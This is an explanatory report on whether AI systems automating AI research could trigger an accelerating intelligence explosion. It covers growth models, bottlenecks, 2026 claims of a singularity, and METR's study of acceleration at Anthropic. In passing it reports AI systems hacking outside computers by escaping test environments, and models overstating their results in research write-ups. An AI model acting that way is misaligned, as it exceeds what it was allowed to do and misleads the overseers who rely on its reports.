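
METR's November update also tested models on work that a program can't easily grade. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's researchers found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

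These tasks are closer to what researchers do when they decide what to work on, so they matter more for the argument about accelerating progress than another doubling on programming tasks would. But they can't yet show a growth rate, because when every design is useless, the score stays at zero whether models are improving quickly from a very low level or not at all. To tell the difference, METR would need to grade the failures more finely or repeat the test until some model succeeds.

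## Would machines that do research make progress speed up further?

Machines that could do AI research as well as people would very probably speed it up, because a company could run far more of them than it could hire researchers. Whether progress would then keep getting faster, as Good expected, depends on whether each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. Most published estimates put AI software slightly above that threshold, but nearly all are too uncertain to rule out a result below it.

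### The premise that carries the weight

Good inferred that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated this inference as a series of premises in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

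1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers makes each premise conditional on nothing stopping the work, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Good's reasoning supports the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. But this works only if greater intelligence brings a matching gain in design ability. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. If the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving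 forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

To defend the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers.

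Chalmers replies to the second objection that his argument need not rely on intelligence if some other ability, such as programming, makes a machine better at building successors with more of that ability. But a runaway gain in programming would matter to everyone else only if other abilities rose with it, and Chalmers leaves open whether they would.

### Doubling times that shrink

None of this says how long an explosion would take. The AI researcher Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out what would happen if machines took over the job of making computers cheaper and faster. In the simplest version of his model, which later writers use, computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next one:

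$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4\ \text{years}$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the model has a finite-time singularity.

Solomonoff's own version has two equations. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

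$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

In Solomonoff's model, money buys machine researchers, whose work makes later ones cheaper. He chose $A$ so that the human community alone would double $x$ every four years. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, $c$ becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, so the date is not very sensitive to the budget. Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before $c$ became infinite. For the middle case, he predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

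A small change removes the singularity. Suppose nobody can produce a new generation of computers in less than three months, because somebody has to make, test and install the chips. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months as well. After 3.75 years, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on,

$$N(t) = 16 \cdot 16^{\,t-3.75}$$

This is a steady exponential. At year four, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. By then speed is growing 16-fold a year, and by year ten computers are about 500 million times as fast. At the old pace of one doubling every two years, they would be only 32 times as fast by year ten.

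### When ideas get harder to find

Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, however much they have already discovered. Economists usually drop both parts of that assumption. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the amount of research labor and $\delta$ is a constant. The parameter $\lambda$, which is at most 1, describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. With $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling their number makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The parameter $\beta$ describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of $A$ cuts its growth rate by 24% with $\beta = 0.4$ and by 43%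 with $\beta = 0.8$.

Now let AI systems do all the research. If $A$ is the amount of research work that a unit of computing can do, and a company has a fixed amount of computing $C$, its research labor is $L = CA$. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta} = kA^{r}, \qquad r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Better software makes the next idea harder to find, but it now also supplies more researchers to look for it. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the second effect is larger and growth speeds up.

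With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the exponent $r$ is 1.2, and each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by 15%. With $\beta = 0.8$, $r$ is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%. If $A$ starts at 1 and is growing at a rate of 100% a year at that moment, the solutions are

$$A = \left(1 - \frac{t}{5}\right)^{-5} \quad \text{and} \quad A = \left(1 + \frac{t}{5}\right)^{5}$$

The first becomes infinite after exactly five years. With an initial growth rate of $g$, Moravec's formula for the date of the singularity becomes $1/((\lambda-\beta)g)$ years. Here are both curves beside an exponential that keeps growing at the initial rate:

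| Years | β = 0.4 | Constant growth rate | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 4.5 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 5 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

After one year, the explosive curve is only about a quarter higher than the slowing one. Researchers measure software progress so badly that they might not be able to tell the two curves apart with a year of data.

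The equation also avoids one of Thorstad's objections. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. But doubling $A$ only means the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers, even if they are no smarter. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

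### Is AI software above the threshold?

Most published estimates give the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ instead of the exponent. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It is 1.5 in the explosive example and 0.75 in the other, and like the exponent it has its threshold at 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with earlier ones:

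| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use central estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if machines did all AI research, the ratio stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They stress that the data are limited and the models simplified.

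Faster economic growth could strengthen the loop, because higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In its simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

Thorstad thinks the history of research suggests that progress would not speed up further. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines can't solve this, because the problems themselves get harder.

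He is right about that, but the growth equation already includes the difficulty as $\beta$. Falling research productivity does not by itself prevent an explosion, as his main example shows. Chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of the number of researchers, so the ratio is about 5. If the researchers had been programs whose number rose in step with chip density, the industry would have had far more of them than it needed. In the economy as a whole, though, research effort has had to double far more often than income, so the ratio is well below 1.

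Thorstad's evidence counts heavily against the assumption that research gets easier. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled an intelligence explosion by assuming that the effort needed for each gain falls as machines get smarter. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom supported the assumption with Moore's law, but the effort behind Moore's law had grown 18-fold, rather than staying roughly constant as he supposed.

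The estimates for AI software have a different weakness because they come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Tadepalli cites an analysis of training methods from 2012 to 2023 that accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency. All but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. If efficiency had grown by only that 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year, the ratio would be near 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, since a company with large computers can still find new methods that work only at that scale. Even so, past progress may overstate how far software could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

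### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if the AI researchers got slightly better every second. In practice, they have to finish a new system before it can help them build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He compares the process to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. With the speaker 30 meters away, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are often too short for us to hear. The steps in AI research can take months.

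If AI researchers in the explosive example get better only once every three months and work at a fixed level in between, $A$ is about 2,400 after five years instead of infinite. Growth is still superexponential, because the percentage gain is bigger every quarter, but $A$ is finite on every date.

The reason is general. Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity by a particular date takes infinitely many rounds before that date. If $T_n$ is the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the improvement it brings, Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if

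$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year, so they meet the first condition. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they don't meet it. The second condition is much easier to meet, because adding the same small amount in every round is enough. If the rounds stop getting shorter, the first condition fails no matter how large the improvements are.

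Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI system could redesign the software around itself in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. He therefore expects that an explosion, if one happens, is more likely to be superexponential growth without a singularity.

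He describes how such an explosion might go if each round multiplies ability by the same factor. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As machines take over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first, as in the three-month version of Solomonoff's model. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

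Thorstad's objection from physical limits concerns that last stage. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows. An explosion driven by software also would not need better chips. These replies address the ultimate limits, but Ord lists nearer ones. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what other methods could achieve with the same computing power, and some skills may lack enough training data. An explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of physics and still far exceed human intelligence.

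Measurements along the way can't settle whether there will be a singularity. Suppose $r$ is 1.2 until $A$ reaches 1,000 and 0.8 from then on. Growth would speed up for almost four years, then slow down and never become infinite. If the two values were swapped, growth would slow for about 15 years but still become infinite about 20 years after that. Ord concludes that measured returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are some evidence against, but neither is conclusive.

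For most practical purposes, this matters less than it seems. In the first case, research capacity still rises a thousandfold in under four years. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

### The tasks machines can't do

The discussion so far has assumed that machines do all the research. If they do only part of it, the remaining work may limit overall progress. Thorstad points to a limit that also applies to parallel processors. If a tenth of the work can't speed up, the whole gets at most ten times faster. At companies that automate coding, progress could depend on the people who decide what to code.

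Tadepalli's model shows how much this depends on whether one kind of work can make up for another. He separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share $\alpha$ of research tasks that machines can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work they do per unit of computing. With unlimited computing, and $L$ human researchers working on the remaining tasks, research capacity can't exceed

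$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how far plentiful work on one task can substitute for scarce work on another. If no substitution is possible, $\sigma = 0$ and machines that do 90% of the tasks raise the limit tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same machines raise the limit about 370-fold. That value comes from an economic model of AI automation, so it is an unreliable guide to how AI laboratories work.

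In this model, an explosion on fixed computing power requires machines both to get more efficient and to learn new tasks. If they don't learn new tasks, the remaining human work soon limits overall progress, and if they don't get more efficient, the company only spreads the same computing power over more work. Older growth models leave out this requirement because in them, quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that by their logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

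Each kind of progress has its own ratio, and both ratios have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. He ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support one. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%.

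The capability estimate depends on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that machines can do every research task shorter than their horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. With his other central values, the ratio would stay above 1 even if horizons doubled only every fifteen months, instead of every 131 days as he assumes. But some of the remaining work may be hard for reasons other than its length. In METR's latest tests, for example, models did badly on tasks that needed judgment.

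A bottleneck can rule out a singularity and still allow a very large speed-up. If machines never learned the last 5% of research tasks, acceleration could not continue indefinitely, but research capacity could still rise to at most 20 times the human level with no substitution between tasks, or about 2,200 times with Tadepalli's central value for substitution.

Davidson and colleagues' simulation leads to a similar conclusion: bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as machines take over tasks fast enough. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), who has modeled AI's effect on different research fields, also finds that the result depends on the share of tasks machines do, how productive they are at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks are. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

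### Experiments and waiting

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Such a company now employs thousands of people at most. If its computers can run 10,000 useful experiments a year, that is ten for each of a thousand researchers, but only one for every hundred if there are a million.

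Better software would ease the shortage, because more efficient training methods also let researchers run experiments with less computing power. Researchers could also waste fewer experiments by choosing better ideas to test. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems already outperform human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But useful experiments may have to get bigger, because an idea that helps a small model can fail in a large one and may need testing at close to full size.

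According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they need that much. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and further research could improve these methods. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, so his 49% does not include this risk.

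Some steps also take time however many chips a company has. A large training run can take three months or more. Developers can get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either approach can help. If neither helps much, the three-month floor in Solomonoff's model may be about right for large training runs.

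Putting so many researchers to work at once is also difficult. The economist Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He also doubts that many copies of one mind are as useful as the same number of different minds. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

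The growth equation allows for some duplicated work through $\lambda$, but it still assumes that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell replaces this assumption with a limit on how much research effort people and machines can use at once, which rises as they get better at dividing and combining work. If the limit rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

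New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, but not an unlimited one. He proposes measuring the increase by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same length of time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

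## Has the turning point been reached, and could anyone tell?

AI already speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown that the speed-up reinforces itself strongly enough to keep growing. The singularity may have begun under the loosest definitions of the term, but not under the strictest. Even an observer who saw every advance in AI research as it happened could need between six months and two years to distinguish an explosion statistically from steady exponential growth.

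### The claims of 2026

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". That summer Elon Musk wrote on X that the singularity had arrived, and a few weeks later Sam Altman said so too. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk pointed to AI systems that had gone past their assumed limits by hacking outside computers and solving open problems in mathematics. Altman had made a similar claim in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that people were already past the event horizon and that the change would be gradual.

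Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the word. He takes it to mean roughly what Good meant, a machine that can do anything an expert can do and much more, and he called the claim "laughable" by that standard. He listed ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had set as a test, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is surely a discovery of that caliber, but it isn't evidence that a machine can write such a screenplay.

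| Speaker | Claim | What "singularity" means here |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | It has arrived | People can't keep up with AI's self-improvement |
| Musk | It has arrived | AI exceeds the limits people had assumed |
| Hassabis | We are in its foothills | Something larger that is still ahead |
| Marcus | It won't come this decade | Machines surpass experts at everything, and people lose control of technology |
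| Bostrom | We may not notice it | A point of no return |

Altman and Marcus could both be right, since AI might be improving too fast for people to follow while still writing poor screenplays. But Altman's definition is easy to meet, because no one person has kept up with all of mathematics for a century. Marcus's second condition is harder to meet. The Week reports that he thinks people could still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't.

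Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the hacking incidents on test environments that the companies had failed to seal off. He accepts that AI is slowly becoming the main way to improve AI, but he compares this to older tools that helped to make better tools, from flint to compilers (programs that translate code for a machine). The comparison is partly fair, since Kurzweil's law also starts from tools that make better tools. But a loop strong enough to keep speeding up without more people or money would be new, because compilers never came close to creating one.

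Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which someone falling in crosses without noticing and can't cross back. Kurzweil had used the same comparison to make a different point, that outsiders can't see past the horizon. In Bostrom's version, we might already have crossed, though he doesn't claim that we have. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compares today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day at work, because it can't keep learning on the job.

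An astronaut falling into a black hole could calculate when she crossed the event horizon if she knew the hole's mass and her distance from it. A similar calculation for AI would require the current rate of progress and the strength of the feedback, and researchers have only rough estimates of both.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will recognize the singularity only in hindsight. Like Kelly, he points out that an exponential curve looks much the same from every point on it, so feeling that we are at a critical point isn't evidence that we are at one. But a rising growth rate bends the line upward on a logarithmic chart, and an observer with enough data points could see the bend.

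### A date that depends on luck

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, answer this for an idealized case. They start from the growth equation for machines that do all AI research, in which $A$ is research capacity per unit of computing. That equation treats progress as a smooth flow. In their version it comes in separate steps, each of which multiplies $A$ by the same factor. The wait for the next step is random, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter, but the average wait shrinks as $A$ grows:

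$$\text{average wait} \propto A^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the benefit of extra researchers and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Li and colleagues take $\lambda - \beta = 0.39$ from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, and they start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. The smooth equation gives a single date for the singularity, 16.7 months after the start. Random steps give a spread of dates instead, and the spread depends on how big the steps are:

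| Size of each step | Average date | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

With hundreds of small steps, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. With tenfold steps, the wait for the first one averages 15 months, so a single lucky or unlucky draw can move the date by a year. Whether the explosion happens at all still depends only on whether $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

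Li and colleagues offer these dates as illustrations, not forecasts. The more general result is that the uncertainty never shrinks relative to the time left. If each step is a doubling, the remaining time has a 90% chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time, however far the process has gone. When doublings take 4.5 months, that range is 10 to 32 months. When they take one month, it is two to seven months. A government that needed twelve months to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months, but in this example they are already faster than that at the beginning.

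All of this assumes that the observer knows $\lambda$ and $\beta$, but one published 90% range for their ratio runs from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues try a distribution that fits this range. It gives a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1, so that an explosion eventually happens. If the ratio is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because the wait grows without limit as the ratio falls toward 1.

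A fixed delay removes the infinity. If each advance takes three months to reach the AI systems doing the research, $\log A$ doubles about every 6.4 months in the smooth version of the model. This is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues then consider an observer who must decide whether steps keep arriving at the original average rate or the rate rises by a known percentage with every step. The observer knows the starting rate, sees each step arrive, and has to decide once, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong in either case.

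Early steps carry almost no information because the two rates are still nearly equal. If the logarithm of the rate rises by $\ell$ per step, then after $k$ steps the two possibilities differ by $k\ell$, and the evidence from the next wait is proportional to the square of that difference. Over $n$ steps the total is roughly

$$\ell^2\left(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2\right) \approx \frac{\ell^2 n^3}{3}$$

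For a 5% error rate, this total has to reach about 11, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{3.2}{\ell^{2/3}}$$

The formula holds for small steps, and Li and colleagues calculated the exact numbers for larger ones:

| Size of each step | Steps needed | Average time to a decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
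| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

An observer can detect acceleration in about half the time if the steps are an eighth of the size, because detection takes about four times as many observations but they arrive eight times as often. If each step is a doubling, AI progress has already reached about eleven times its original pace by the time the observer is confident that it has sped up.

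Real observers don't know the starting rate exactly. Li and colleagues think, but have not proved, that such observers would need about 1.6 times as many steps as one who does know it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of steps is enough. This limit is separate from Ord's result that finite data can't settle whether growth will become infinite.

Real observers also see papers and models rather than individual advances, and some of the papers are wrong. Li and colleagues mention a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. A new model combines many advances into one visible step, so the public record is closer to the bottom rows of the table than to the top. Release timing can also mislead, because companies that release models more often seem to progress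 faster. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by interpolating between record-setting models when it tested for acceleration.

### Inside Anthropic

People inside an AI company can see much smaller steps. METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff members. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

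Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could have explained the same record as a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, though METR considers this number very uncertain. Taken at face value, the figures attribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to AI, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. AI contributed mainly by assisting human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's expectation that fully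 autonomous work "will play a larger role soon".

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what is missing, including how progress divides between computing, data and algorithms, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. For everyone else, the 80% is therefore a well-informed opinion, which has some value, rather than a result they can reproduce.

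METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR lists reasons why its figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterward look like acceleration. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

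Even if 1.9 is exactly right, it is only one ratio between two periods. A company that had moved once to faster exponential growth would produce the same ratio as one in the early stages of an explosion. To tell them apart, METR would have to repeat the study and see whether the pace had risen again.

### More AI or more money?

According to Naam's summary in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

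This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments and buy more data. Some of the disagreement is also about how to classify spending on running AI agents, which is both a larger input and a greater use of AI. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If research at OpenAI sped up that month, AI may well have done the extra work, but the company also spent much more on AI.

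The feedback argument requires a loop that sustains itself, in which better AI supplies more research without a growing budget, as in the growth equation, which holds computing power fixed. An acceleration that depends on spending 62% more each month will end when spending can no longer grow that fast. Imas and Garicano's explanation therefore seriously weakens the case for treating the 1.9 as proof of a self-sustaining loop, but it does much less to weaken the claim that AI now does useful research.

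### How much faster do researchers work?

Anthropic's employees gave far more dramatic answers than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had good reason to treat this as very weak evidence. In early 2025, it ran an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI on programming tasks. Experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterward believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

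AI tools have become much better since, but the experiment has become harder to repeat. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers probably benefit most from AI, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once. Its pilot experiment on researcher speed-up gave a figure of 1.8 times, well above the 2025 result and far below 12.

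Code output is another possible measure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It describes two "inflection points" in this output, one in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and one in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Neither is an inflection point in the mathematical sense. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

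METR (2026) tried to convert the figure into research output. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time writing code and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then raises their output by a factor of

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It could be even lower if the new code is wordier.

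A more productive staff does not speed up an AI company's progress by the same factor, because experiments still need chips and time. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold gain. If progress depends on a fixed power of staff productivity, the exponent is about 0.19, since $40^{0.19} \approx 2$. The twelvefold gain from the Slack polls would then make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that a fortyfold speed-up of researchers would do much more than double the rate of progress. On that view, the staff must be greatly overestimating their gains, or progress would already be faster than METR found.

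### Research without people

Tests in which AI systems work on their own give much less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence of inventiveness.

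In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, though the failure fits METR's finding that models do badly when the work calls for judgment.

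METR has also compared what people and machines achieve for the same money. It used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models each spend up to $10,000 per attempt, starting from a record set in March 2026.

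The older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. AI was better value than a person on small budgets, but above about $3,300 even the best model was worse value. Returns diminished within a single project because, after the first few cheap ideas, later ones cost more than people would charge.

These results don't contradict the 1.9 from Anthropic. People there choose the questions and judge the answers while AI does a growing share of the work in between, but in the tests AI works without people. The tests also used models older than the ones behind Anthropic's latest progress, and at the current pace a few months' difference is substantial. The tests are evidence against the idea that machines have already taken over the whole loop, which is the premise of Good's explosion.

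### Is the loop strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. On a scale where a loop of strength 1 just sustains itself, today's would be between 0.1 and 0.2.

In the simplest kind of loop, each unit of progress leads to $s$ further units, which lead to $s^2$ more, and so on:

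$$1 + s + s^2 + s^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-s} \qquad (s < 1)$$

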